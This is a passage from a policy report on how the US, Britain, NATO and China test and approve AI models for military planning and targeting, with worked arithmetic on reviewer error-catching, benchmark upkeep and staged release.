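Experiments suggest that the first kind is common. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), volunteers decided whether people in briefly shown images were enemies or civilians, and then whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed with each choice at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. The volunteers were not trained targeting staff, and the images disappeared too quickly for them to check anything, so the size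 of the effect may not be the same in a headquarters.

Training might help, but a short introductory course could leave staff more trusting of AI than before. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). People who knew nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

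Kane and Chaudhry see a particular danger in language models, because fluent text with precise coordinates and a ranked list looks like finished staff work. The Army War College team had this problem in a wargame, when it took half an hour to notice that a plan from GPT-4o was bad.

A test of the model alone cannot measure how many of its errors reviewers will catch. Suppose a share *e* of the proposed targets are wrong and reviewers catch a share *c* of those. The share of proposals that become wrong strikes is *e*(1 − *c*), but a model test estimates only *e*. If 2 per cent of 1,000 proposals are wrong and careful reviewers catch 90 per cent of the errors, two wrong strikes remain. If the same reviewers are rushed and catch only half, ten remain, although the model's score has not changed.

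A more accurate model can lead to more wrong strikes. Suppose a new version halves the error rate to 1 per cent, but staff come to trust it and catch only 70 per cent of the errors. Three wrong strikes would then remain instead of two. These figures are invented, but they show why testers need to measure both the model's error rate and the share of errors staff catch each time the model changes.

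Testers can measure *c* by planting errors. They could hide 100 outdated records in a realistic target list and count how many the staff catch at wartime speed, then give a comparable list to a similar team working without Maven. If one team caught 80 and the other 60, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about 8 to 32 percentage points, provided that each planted error was a separate problem. Because the testers create the errors instead of waiting for them, they need far fewer trials than the thousands required to rule out a rare fault.

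### From one strike to untested AI

An investigator would have to establish which component failed before blaming the deaths in Minab on untested AI. The public accounts suggest several possible failures: the database entry, the missing link to the analyst's notes, Maven's recommendation, the staff who trusted it and the commanders who reportedly bypassed warnings. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people. But human error and AI error are not entirely separate explanations, since over-reliance is a failure of both people and AI. No published evidence shows that Claude produced a false statement about the school.

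Responsibility is just as hard to assign in an earlier case. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that during the 2019 raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's image recognition spotted a vehicle that American personnel had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. If he is right, the software correctly found a vehicle but the judgement about who was in it was wrong.

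Torpey mentions an episode from September in which a special operations analyst used a chatbot that invented a cargo of nuclear weapon components on a Chinese-flagged ship, and US forces nearly boarded the ship. The language model's error is easier to identify here than in the Minab case. The episode is also better evidence for testing models, because questions with known answers might have exposed the chatbot's tendency to invent facts.

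The investigator would also need to know whether a test would have caught the fault. An ordinary accuracy test would probably have passed Maven, since the system treated the site as the database listed it. Interoperability testing might also have missed the problem, because testers check the exchanges listed in the requirements, and perhaps nobody required a link between the analyst's notes and the targeting database. A staff exercise with outdated records planted in the data would have had a better chance of catching it, but only if its designers had thought of that failure beforehand.

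Palantir has since added features that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that an automatic check was feasible before the war, but it does not show that the check would have caught the Minab record. Nobody has published how many errors the features miss or how often they raise false alarms.

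The hardest thing to find out is how often strikes planned without AI go wrong in the same way. People have long made such mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed overwhelmed personnel. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) covers two attacks in Yemen in 2025, but nobody can use them to compare strikes planned with and without AI without knowing whether AI helped to plan them.

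Somalia offers a rough comparison of US strikes before and after Maven's image recognition arrived in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), citing Shabibi's investigation, reports that Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52, but most of the threefold increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump had also designated part of the country an "area of active hostilities", which changed the rules for strikes there. The data do not support the claim that Maven made strikes safer, but they are not enough to show that it made them more dangerous.

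The Iran war alone does not provide enough evidence to establish an error rate. If Minab were the only mistake among the first 1,000 targets, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 0.03 to 5.6 mistakes per 1,000, with the upper limit more than 200 times the lower. This also assumes that outsiders have found every mistake, and they are much more likely to hear about a strike on a school full of children than one on a warehouse that held only furniture.

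One argument for stricter review holds despite all these gaps. If staff strike ten times as many targets in a day at the same error rate, they will make ten times as many mistakes that day. Lawfare similarly argues that AI can turn bad data into bad results at greater speed and scale. The total number of mistakes over a whole war may not rise as much, because a faster system may work through the same list of targets sooner. By July, Central Command's chief had reportedly told Washington that its list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. But carrying out the strikes in fewer days leaves less time to discover a mistake before repeating it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

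## How Britain, NATO and China handle the same problem

Britain and NATO both buy software from Palantir, the company behind Maven, and want to put new AI models into use quickly. Britain publishes its main rules on approving military AI, and NATO has published how long its Maven purchase took. China's armed forces also buy language models, but outsiders can see little of their testing.

### Britain's rules on dependable AI

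Britain's main rules are in Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). They cover many uses, including language models for personnel work and logistics planning tools, such as a convoy-planning assistant. Common office tools such as Microsoft Copilot are exempt if the risk from their output is low, though users must still check that output. The exemption would probably cover a clerk who uses Copilot to summarise minutes.

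A project team rates the ethical risk of each use by its likelihood and impact. The rating determines who must approve the use.

| Ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A department-wide body, such as the Investments Approvals Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation responsible, such as the Army, which can delegate the decision |

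The American Responsible AI process has no comparable signature. But the British rating measures the risk that remains if safeguards are "in place and working as intended", so a team that overrates its safeguards can get a dangerous use approved at a low level. The convoy planners might rate their assistant as a moderate risk because officers check every route. If tired officers miss half the bad routes, the real risk is higher and the assistant should have gone to a higher level for approval.

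The approver needs evidence from several kinds of check:

- a definition of the conditions in which the system will work, with performance targets for those conditions;
- tests that cover unusual cases, and inputs outside those conditions;
- an analysis of hazards and of ways an enemy could interfere;
- legal advice, and an assessment of the effects on everyone the system may affect;
- a statement of who is responsible and how people stay in control.

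Where AI replaces human work, a team may be able to argue that the AI is no riskier than the people it replaces. JSP 936 gives route planning as an example. The convoy planners could test this by giving their 300 stored problems to both the assistant and experienced officers. Matching the officers' average would not be enough if the assistant's rare mistakes were much worse than theirs.

After an update, testers must check both old and new behaviour, in case the system has lost an ability. If a system in service goes outside acceptable limits, the ministry must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it. JSP 936 also requires risk management to keep pace with change in AI, but sets no time limit for approving or retesting a model.

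The rules for suppliers are harder to apply to frontier models. The team must have as much confidence in AI from outside as in AI made for the ministry, and it must document where all the training data came from, information that frontier developers seldom disclose. A team that cannot comply can adapt the requirements if it assesses and manages the extra risk. The cover note also describes the rules as an "aiming point or ideal end state" and tells teams to plan how they will reach compliance.

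Like the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board, this flexibility lets a project go ahead without meeting every requirement. The British method at least requires a risk assessment, whereas the American memorandum sets no criteria for a waiver. But JSP 936 sets no deadline for full compliance, so a temporary exception could last for years.

### How the British rules work in practice

The fullest account comes from Britain's Ministry of Defence itself, whose *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises statements from the responsible AI senior officers nominated by 17 defence organisations. These officers set up oversight and submit a yearly statement, but they do not test or certify systems. The ministry said its work on responsible AI was at a "formative stage".

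All the officers' statements reported a shortage of qualified people, which the ministry called the most significant challenge. Over half the organisations had introduced AI ethics guidance and training. Several wanted more consistent contract terms, and the ministry warned that organisations without enough expertise could duplicate work or accept poor products. GAO found similar problems in the United States, which suggests that American rules and Hegseth's cuts are not the only causes.

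GAO's evidence is stronger because its auditors work outside the Pentagon. The British ministry summarised its own organisations' accounts and did not publish how many uses they had approved, refused or stopped. No independent audit of JSP 936 had been found by early December 2026. *Supporting Resources*, a page for users of the ministry's AI ethics cards, says the public also cannot read the second part of the rules, which contains the toolkit for assessing ethical risk.

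A smaller gap is that the ministry does not centrally track AI use in its policy documents and leaves staff to verify what AI produces. A freedom of information request revealed this, according to *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026). JSP 936 requires staff to label documents produced with AI, unless the tool is outside its scope. Without a central record, the ministry will find it hard to check whether staff follow that rule.

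Meanwhile, pressure for speed has grown. In June 2026 John Healey, then defence secretary, and the ministry's other leaders told all staff in *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026) that they aimed to make frontier models available "as soon as possible across all classifications". They also planned to work with the American government on access to US models, but set no equivalent of the Pentagon's 30 days.

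The same letter sets out a more ambitious testing plan than Hegseth's January memorandum does. The ministry would work with Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, on ways to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task". That would address the main cause of delay after an update, but the leaders promised only to "explore" it. Testing a model for "any task" would also require people who know the task, and the institute's staff are unlikely to know, for example, how a brigade moves fuel.

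Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, call for mandatory testing and more transparency. JSP 936 already requires a good deal of testing, so another rule might change little. Publishing which teams have adapted the requirements, and why, would be more useful.

### The Palantir agreement

Britain's best-documented recent purchase is a three-year, £240.6 million agreement with Palantir that runs from April 2026. The award notice, the Ministry of Defence's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2025), describes data analysis to support decisions, including "live operational decision making". A minister told the House of Lords that the software supports "AI-enabled analysis", according to Westminster Brief's *Palantir* (2026).

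The ministry decided on the award and published the notice on December 17, 2025, and could sign the agreement 13 days later. These dates reveal little about the speed of procurement, because it is not public when the ministry set its requirement. The agreement also continued an earlier one, so staff were already using the software.

The Ministry of Defence chose Palantir without a competition. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, gave the legal grounds in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2026). He said that only Palantir could supply the services, for technical reasons, and that there were no reasonable alternatives. He added that changing supplier would bring incompatible products and "disproportionate technical difficulties". In a later answer, also carried by Parallel Parliament, he cited the need to keep critical capabilities running.

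The opposition's defence spokesman, James Cartlidge, asked in the Commons why British firms had no chance to compete (Parallel Parliament). In June 2026 the cross-party Science, Innovation and Technology Committee disputed the broader idea that the public sector has no alternative. Its *MPs warn that Palantir's increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026) calls the company's growing role an "unacceptable point of weakness" and argues that other firms can supply similar software. The committee examined the whole public sector, particularly the health service, so its finding does not prove that another company could have taken over the defence work by April. But Pollard's second ground supports the committee's concern about lock-in, because if leaving a supplier is already too difficult, each renewal will probably make it harder.

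Parliament and the public have had trouble examining the Ministry of Defence's contract with Palantir. Departments must publish such contracts within 90 days or explain why they are withholding them. *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract* (Amin, 2026) reports that the ministry did neither and later blamed an administrative error.

While the ministry was awarding Palantir the agreement, the company also led a private review of how the ministry buys software. Amin and Geoghegan (2026), in *Revealed*, used internal documents to show that the review urged less paperwork and lighter scrutiny of new deals. The ministry rejected only one of the review's 35 recommendations outright. Some of the advice may be sound, since suppliers know which forms waste time. But they also gain from weaker checks, so the ministry should have disclosed Palantir's role at the time.

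No public document gives the software's risk rating under JSP 936, names the official who approved it or reports the results of any tests. The ministry may have this information. A minister's statement that "established legal and assurance frameworks" apply does not show what reviewers found.

Another concern is who could shut the system down. Pollard said in an answer on Parallel Parliament that the contract prevents Palantir from ending the ministry's use on its own. Cole and Wilkinson report that British politicians still worry about an American "kill switch", and a contract with Palantir cannot bind the American government. JSP 936 addresses this kind of risk by advising teams to check whether foreign export controls could stop them from maintaining or upgrading their AI.

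One newer contract, like the Pentagon's modular open architecture, is meant to reduce dependence on any single model. In December 2026 the government awarded £3.1 million to the British company Arondite, whose software will let the armed forces exchange models from different suppliers "without replacing the systems underneath", according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). Each exchange would still need its own tests. Three weeks before the award, the Royal Navy had agreed to deploy Arondite's software across the Commando Force, according to the Ministry of Defence's *UK Commandos to get AI-enabled edge from British scale-up Arondite* (2026).

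### NATO's purchase of Maven

NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System, MSS NATO, on March 25, 2025. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys and runs much of the alliance's technology, reports in *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* that the process took six months from setting out the requirement to acquiring the system. NATO called this one of the fastest procurements in its history.

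NCIA bought the system for the NATO command that plans and runs the alliance's military operations. On April 14 NATO said the command would begin using it within 30 days. If the command met that deadline, first use came no more than 50 days after the purchase and less than eight months after the requirement. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) noted that NATO did not disclose the price.

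NATO probably moved quickly in part because it bought a product that American commands already used heavily. NATO's engineers did not have to develop the map, the database or the planning tools. American experience could also have provided evidence about reliability, though a headquarters with staff from many countries works differently from an American one.

It is unclear what testing or security accreditation followed the purchase. NATO may have done both before first use and kept the results secret. Thirty days could be enough to check user accounts and network connections on a mature product, but it is a short time for a realistic staff exercise unless NATO had started preparing one before it signed.

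Janes, the defence publisher, later reported that Maven was running at NATO's operational headquarters in Belgium and at a joint command in the Netherlands. A senior NATO officer, Vice Admiral Morley, told Janes that users were "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". He wanted care taken over how data entered and left the system. His comments suggest that NATO installed the system well before it understood the full effect on its work. This is common with new software, but it matters more when the software supports military decisions.

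NATO's operational headquarters also plans to use Maven to bring in "new, emerging AI models", according to IoT Now's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). A test from spring 2025 would therefore cover only the models in the system at that time. In November 2024, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was working on a certification standard for responsible AI, according to JSP 936, but it is unclear whether the board finished it before Maven entered service.

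### Sharing AI between allies

Allies that use the same product solve part of the interoperability problem. Britain's Palantir notice requires the software to work with the Palantir systems of NATO and other allies. Two headquarters on the same platform can share a map layer or a list of vehicles with little translation. An ally with different software needs an interface, and may feel pressure to buy Palantir too.

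Correctly formatted data can still mislead, for example when it uses the wrong map grid. If an ally sends the convoy planners a fuel report in litres and the assistant reads the figures as US gallons, it will plan for nearly four times as much fuel as the unit has. Interoperability testers would need to run whole planning tasks with real allied data to catch such faults.

Security approval is harder to share. Each country decides what can run on its networks, and NATO has its own, so an American authority to operate cannot by itself serve as approval for a NATO headquarters. Even if officials reuse the evidence behind it, they have to decide which allied staff can see which data, and whether a model could reveal one country's secrets in an answer to a user from another.

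A deadline is harder to meet when more countries must approve a model. Suppose five allies share a planning system, and each has a 90 per cent chance of finishing its review of a new model within 30 days. If the reviews are independent, the chance that all five finish in time is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. With ten allies it falls to 35 per cent. In practice the reviews may depend on the same supplier documents, which would make the countries more likely to meet or miss the deadline together.

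The allies could wait for the slowest reviewer, but then everyone would use the older model until that review was finished. If they instead let each country update when it is ready, two headquarters might put the same report into the same software and get different plans. Each plan would then need to be labelled with the model version that produced it.

National limits on use are the hardest to reconcile. Britain, unlike the United States, has ratified the protocol that requires legal review of new weapons. British policy requires "meaningful human control", while the Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". The two requirements may lead to the same decision in most cases, but a coalition cannot assume they always will.

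JSP 936 acknowledges that allies may develop or use AI in ways incompatible with British policy. Before British forces use foreign AI, the responsible senior officer must be satisfied that it meets that policy and provide a statement of ethical assurance. When Britain shares its own AI, the officer should check as far as possible that the ally will use it acceptably. The second check is weaker because Britain has little control over AI once an ally has it.

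A shared Maven could create such a conflict without anyone exchanging a model. An American officer might use a language model to rank targets under American rules, then pass the list to a British officer. The British officer would need to know that AI had produced the ranking, and which checks people had made, before deciding whether British policy allowed its use. A list of only names and coordinates would omit both facts. The data format could include this information, but the allies would first have to agree to record it.

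A House of Commons committee report recommends that allies understand what each wants from defence AI and share standards "where appropriate". Common test methods would save the most time, because allies can agree on how often a model misreads a report even if they disagree about what to let it do. Each country could then make its own legal and ethical decisions from the same results.

### Chinese purchases

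Chinese military procurement notices offer some evidence of demand for AI. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied more than 2,800 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. It found that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) buys from private companies and universities as well as large state arms makers. In October 2025, Reuters reported that about a dozen PLA tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek's models and one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen.

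Both developers release models that buyers can download. A military unit can run its own copy and keep the version it has tested, so the developer cannot change or withdraw it. American users of hosted models face that risk, but a unit running its own copy has to find and fix faults itself.

The public record of PLA purchases is thin and selective. It omits secret purchases, and researchers who search for a model's name will miss notices that describe the product in general terms. A tender shows what a unit wanted but not whether it received a working system. Research papers and patents are even weaker evidence, because many describe ideas that no unit has adopted.

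In a 2021 position paper on military AI, the Chinese government called for better safety assessment and for weapons that people can stop at any time. These commitments to other governments do not show what a PLA testing team does when it receives a language model. The PLA may have detailed requirements in documents that outsiders cannot read, so the lack of public rules is not evidence that it skips testing.

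### Speed and public evidence compared

The table includes the United States for comparison.

| Buyer | Speed | Approving authority | Public evidence of review | Means of stopping a deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30-day target; about 56 days for the one measurable update | A named official for security; no single signature for ethics | Outside audits, but no test results for models on GenAI.mil | The official can revoke the authority to operate |
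| Britain | No fixed target; total time for the Palantir award not established | Depends on the risk rating, up to ministers | Published rules and a self-assessment, but no results for the Palantir software | The ministry must withdraw a system that goes outside acceptable limits |
| NATO | Six months from requirement to purchase; use expected within 30 days of the announcement | NCIA made the purchase; the authority that approved use is not established | Not established | Not established |
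| China | Not established | Not established | Some procurement notices, which are weak evidence of testing | A stated policy that people can stop weapons; the procedure is not established |

None of the three offers an example of a fast purchase with a documented review. NATO bought Maven quickly but has not shown how it tested the system. Britain has the clearest rules on approval, but it has not published a case in which a team followed them from requirement to deployment. The Arondite project could become such a case if the ministry published the date of each model change, the tests that followed and which office approved the change.

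## Policy studies and designs for continuous review

Researchers have worked mostly from written rules because there is no published example of a fast and well-documented review. Lugo and Davis followed an imaginary programme through the Pentagon's main route for software. Sean Courtney, a Navy officer, compared how the Army, Navy and Air Force buy and approve AI. Both studies, from 2026, found that much of the delay and confusion comes from a lack of instructions about what evidence is enough.

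### An imaginary targeting programme

Lugo and Davis used policy scenario analysis, a way of trying out a policy on an invented case before applying it to a real one. Their case is an AI programme that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, and has to run on field equipment with poor connections. They looked up what the rules required the programme office to write down, check or decide at five points in the planning phase.

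They then applied the same steps to a conventional flight planner, which works out fuel-efficient routes with fixed logic and does not learn from data. If the guidance worked for the flight planner but failed for the targeting system, the cause was probably particular to AI rather than a general weakness in the guidance.

Lugo and Davis rated guidance "explicit" if it assigned a duty, set a trigger or required specific content. They rated it "partial" if it covered the subject too loosely for different programmes to apply it in the same way, and "absent" if a programme would have to work out its own answer.

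| Concern | Rating for the targeting system | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | No minimum requirements for data origins, labelling quality or versions |
| Testing | Explicit | The advice specific to AI is in supplementary guidance |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No record linking each release to its data, model and software |
| Updates and support | Partial | No clear triggers for retraining or a new approval |
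| Human oversight | Partial | No required document or review point to check that operators can override the system |

The same guidance was generally adequate for the flight planner on all five concerns. The weakness on updates matters most for frontier models. Without a trigger for performance checks, a programme office may treat a new model as an ordinary software update and skip them. The convoy planners' headquarters had this problem when its developer released a new version, because it had no rule for deciding which findings had lapsed.

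Poor traceability would make failures harder to investigate. If the targeting system picked the wrong building, the team might not be able to tell whether the cause was a software fault, corrupted training data or an altered model. The team also could not be sure of restoring a version that worked.

The good rating for testing needs some caution because the main software and testing instructions give little guidance on setting a pass mark for a system whose answers vary. The Chief Digital and AI Office provides that guidance, but a programme office that never finds it could follow the main instructions and still test an AI system as if it always gave the same answer to the same input.

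The author with defence procurement experience made all the ratings alone, so we don't know how far a second expert would have agreed. The written definitions help, but another analyst might reasonably have rated human oversight "absent", because the pathway requires no document for it. Lugo and Davis also warn that their findings may apply less well to simpler office tools such as GenAI.mil.

The study's set of documents dates from November 2025, before Hegseth's January memorandum. The September 2026 software instruction, with its rules on benchmarks, probably closes part of the gap on updates. The Barrier Removal Board may have widened other gaps, because it can waive department policies that the study treated as fixed.

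Lugo and Davis propose a branch of the software pathway for AI programmes. It would require an annex on training and test data, a record of what went into each release, and a support plan that lists the events that trigger retraining, a return to the old version or a new approval. These changes would take little extra work, since they mostly add sections to documents that programmes already write. A team would then know when to review a model but would still need a quick way to do it.

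### Test results that do not transfer between services

*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Naval Postgraduate School symposium paper, reports that in all three services it routinely takes three to six months or longer to obtain an authority to operate, at least three times the 30-day target. Courtney cites no data for the range, and Carroll found no official baseline, so the figure is best read as an insider's estimate.

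Some of the delay comes from repeated work. Each service's testers decide for themselves how many trials they need, which statistical methods they accept and which attacks to simulate. Courtney gives the example of an AI system that the Air Force has certified to predict faults in aircraft engines. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, its testers would not have to accept, or even read, the Air Force's results.

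If the receiving service labels its data differently, its staff must also convert the data before they can test the model on it. The Army needs separate assessments for office and field use, because approval for its office network does not extend to devices in the field.

In the fiscal 2026 defence act, Congress ordered a partial remedy: the Pentagon must set up a team by June 2026 to write common standards for assessing AI models. The framework is due by June 2027, which Courtney considers too late for the department's seven leading projects.

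Courtney's own remedy is a joint board that would match the length of the review to the risk.

| Tier | Examples | Review | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots, document summaries, office automation | Automated security scans and benchmarks | 72 hours |
| 2 | Logistics planning, intelligence aids, fault prediction | One service certifies the model, and others check how it fits their systems | 15 days |
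| 3 | Targeting, autonomous weapons, combat systems | A full argument, backed by test evidence, that the system is trustworthy enough for its setting | None stated |

The convoy assistant would fall into tier 2. Sorting by risk is sensible because it saves scarce testers for the systems that can do the most harm. But the tier depends on the department's stated use for a model, and users may use it for something else. For example, a chatbot that passed review in 72 hours could be running an agent that a user built to plan convoys.

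The head of the Chief Digital and AI Office would chair the board, so the office that leads adoption would also lead certification. Courtney expects the services to resist losing control and suggests returning control to them if the board misses its own deadlines in the first 18 months. That would give the board a strong reason to decide quickly, but it would face no similar penalty for approving a faulty model.

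### A bill of materials for AI

A bill of materials is a list of the parts in a product. Courtney proposes one for every AI model that moves between services, with seven parts:

- a description of the model, its performance and its known weaknesses;
- a description of the training and test data;
- a history of how the developer trained the model;
- a list of any ready-made models inside it, with their licences;
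- a list of the other software it needs;
- the results of adversarial security tests;
- the government's rights to use each component.

The security results would fill the gap Courtney considers most urgent. Under current rules, security staff and operational testers can work separately, so a system could perform well in an exercise and still be easy for an enemy to manipulate. Courtney wants adversarial tests to be a compulsory part of model testing, with both sets of results in one document.

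For a frontier model, the headquarters could complete only part of the list, because developers generally keep their training data and methods secret. Even an incomplete list would be useful. If the developer leaves the data section blank, the receiving service knows it has to test for weaknesses that the data might have revealed. Comparing the lists for two versions would also show which components had changed.

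Courtney admits that the paper contains no cost estimates. Nobody has tried the tiers or the bill of materials on a real transfer, and there is no sign that the Pentagon has adopted either.

### How many review teams a department needs

A calculation with illustrative figures shows why hiring more reviewers would not be enough. If a department uses six lines of models, each developer releases an update every two months, and the department reviews every update, it has 36 reviews a year. If one team needs 45 working days for a review, the year's work is 36 × 45 = 1,620 team-days. A team works about 230 days a year, and 1,620 ÷ 230 is just over seven, so the department needs eight teams. If a review takes nine days, the work falls to 324 team-days and two teams can do it.

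Eight teams could keep up with new versions and gradually clear a backlog, but they would miss the 30-day target every time, because each review takes 45 working days, or 63 calendar days. That is slightly longer than the two months between versions, so users who switched to each update immediately would never be using a reviewed version.

To meet the target, a team must either finish within about 21 working days of a model's release or start before the release. The table shows one way a 45-day review might shrink to nine days.

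| Task | Days by hand | Days with a standing automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Connect the model and check its settings | 8 | 1 |
| Run and mark the stored problems | 15 | 1 |
| Run adversarial tests | 10 | 1 |
| Hold a staff exercise | 5 | 5 |
| Write up the results and decide | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 9 |

The staff exercise takes up more than half of the shorter review, because software cannot shorten the week that officers spend using the assistant. It is the only task on the list that measures whether officers catch the model's mistakes, but a department in a hurry would be tempted to drop it.

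Two teams may also be too few if developers release models at the same time. If all six updates arrived together, two teams would finish the last review after 27 working days, or more than five weeks. Three teams would need 18 working days and could meet the target.

The calculation assumes one review for each version. If each version needed a separate nine-day review for each of five uses, the work would return to 1,620 team-days and the department would again need eight teams. Sharing results between uses therefore saves as much work as making each review five times faster.

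### Benchmarks that run again after each update

Automated benchmarks are the main proposal for shortening reviews. For the convoy assistant, the process could work like this:

1. Logistics officers write problems with known answers and agree a pass mark.
2. Testers store the problems where the developer cannot see them.
3. When a new version arrives, a program sends it every problem, using the same instructions, documents and tools as the real assistant.
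4. The program marks the answers and compares them with the old version's, problem by problem.
5. Officers examine each new failure and any answer that the program cannot mark.
6. A named official accepts the version, limits its use or refuses it.

Steps 3 and 4 might take hours. Most of the work is writing the problems, which the headquarters largely does before the update arrives.

*Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends that benchmarking begin before the Pentagon awards a contract. Companies would have to put their products through the benchmarks, and buyers would use the scores to choose between products. Testing would continue after deployment, and programmes could reuse each other's tests from a central library. The library goes further than GAO's call for agencies to collect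 lessons from their AI purchases, because the next buyer can run a stored test.

The memo proposes adding $10 million to an existing $10 million budget for testing and research. It warns that benchmarking an advanced model can cost millions, but its example is GPT-3, a 2020 model that is a poor guide to current costs. It adds that experts disagree on how often to retest a deployed model. Testing every announced update is an obvious minimum. If the developer of a hosted model might change it without notice, the headquarters could also run a small sample of the tests every day.

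### Mystic Depot

In March 2026, the Pentagon asked industry for a system to assess new AI models "as they are released", according to the announcement quoted in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026). The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, runs the project, called Mystic Depot, with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

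The project has two parts. The first is a harness, software that connects to a model, runs the tests, scores the answers and reports the results. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026), it must work with any supplier's model and on networks with no outside connection. It should also simulate failing networks and run automated attacks on the model. The second part is a method for writing benchmarks for unclassified, Secret and Top Secret work. ExecutiveGov reported that suppliers must break each mission into tasks that testers can measure, and use open models to set a baseline for the scores.

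The most promising requirement is to compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together, which most earlier tests did not do. Each comparison would still need trained staff, so the harness could organise the test and record the results but not shorten it much.

Companies had until March 24 to respond. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *Open Solicitations* page, the unit often makes awards within 60 to 90 days, which would have meant an award by late June. No award was public by early December 2026. The department may have chosen a supplier without announcing it, but there is no public evidence that anyone has used the system to review a model.

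### How benchmarks wear out

The Pentagon asked Mystic Depot's bidders for "gaming resistance" because a benchmark loses its value once developers can train on it. Even if the headquarters keeps the problems on a secure computer, it has to send them to a model to test it, and a developer that hosts the model may be able to read them. The headquarters needs a contract or a separate government cloud that prevents the developer from seeing the problems.

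Benchmarks also become less useful over time even if their questions never leak. Models may improve until they all score close to 100 per cent, at which point the test cannot distinguish between them. The work also changes, so problems about last year's trucks and roads may not reveal that a model cannot plan for a new vehicle with a shorter range.

The headquarters can replace some of its problems at each update. If it writes 30 new ones for each of six updates a year, and each takes three to five hours, as the WARBENCH scenarios did, the work would take 540 to 900 hours, or about 30 to 50 per cent of one person's working year. Replacing more problems also makes it harder to compare new scores with old ones. Keeping most of the set and adding some fresh problems is a reasonable compromise, but the headquarters should give more weight to the fresh ones if the two sets of scores begin to differ.

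### Approval that continues while monitoring holds

The September 2026 software instruction requires continuous authorisation, in which the official first approves the development process, the security controls and a set of limits. Software then reports whether the system stays within those limits. A new version can enter service under the existing approval if it passes the automated checks. If a measurement crosses a limit, the owner must fix the fault, return to the old version or ask for a new decision.

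This works well for things software can measure, such as missing security patches or unusual logins. It is harder to apply to a model's judgement. The headquarters could track how often officers reject the assistant's routes, but Lugo and Davis found no standard for how far performance may fall before a programme has to act.

The rejection rate can also mislead, since it falls both when the routes improve and when officers stop checking them. Deliberately planting errors in some routes would help show which is happening.

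Another objection is that monitoring finds a failure only after somebody has used the model. Suppose an update introduces a fault that affects one plan in 200, and the headquarters makes ten plans a day. The first bad plan will appear after 20 days on average. If officers catch only half of the bad plans, they will on average take 40 days to catch one and miss one other before then. That may be tolerable for supply requests that somebody checks again at the depot, but it is not tolerable for a strike.

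Returning to the old version also requires the developer to keep it available. A White House budget office memorandum that Lugo and Davis reviewed recommends contract terms covering this, along with performance standards that a new version must meet before deployment. Courtney proposes adding monitoring results to the Chief Digital and AI Office's monthly reports, which now focus on new systems, and holding quarterly joint test reviews for the leading projects.

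### Staged release

Staged release limits how many people a bad update can affect. The department first runs the new model alongside the old one, without letting anyone act on its answers. It then gives the model to a small group and extends it to everyone if the results are good. The department keeps the old version ready throughout.

Suppose an office has 1,000 users who each make one request a day, and it gives an update to 50 of them for ten working days. Those 50 would make 500 requests, compared with 10,000 if everyone had received the update. A fault that affects one request in 100 would almost certainly appear during the trial. A fault that affects one in 1,000 would have only a 39 per cent chance of appearing, and somebody would still have to notice it.

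The method suits GenAI.mil, which has enough users for a small trial to be informative. It suits a single headquarters less well, because a few dozen convoy plans reveal little about rare faults. The first stage can still save the headquarters time, since staff there can compare the two models' plans for real convoys before anyone relies on the new one. Since Hegseth did not define "deployed", the department might count a release to the first 50 users as meeting the 30-day target.

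### Testing before public release

A 45-day review could meet the target if the team started at least 33 calendar days before the public release, but starting that early would require the developer's cooperation.

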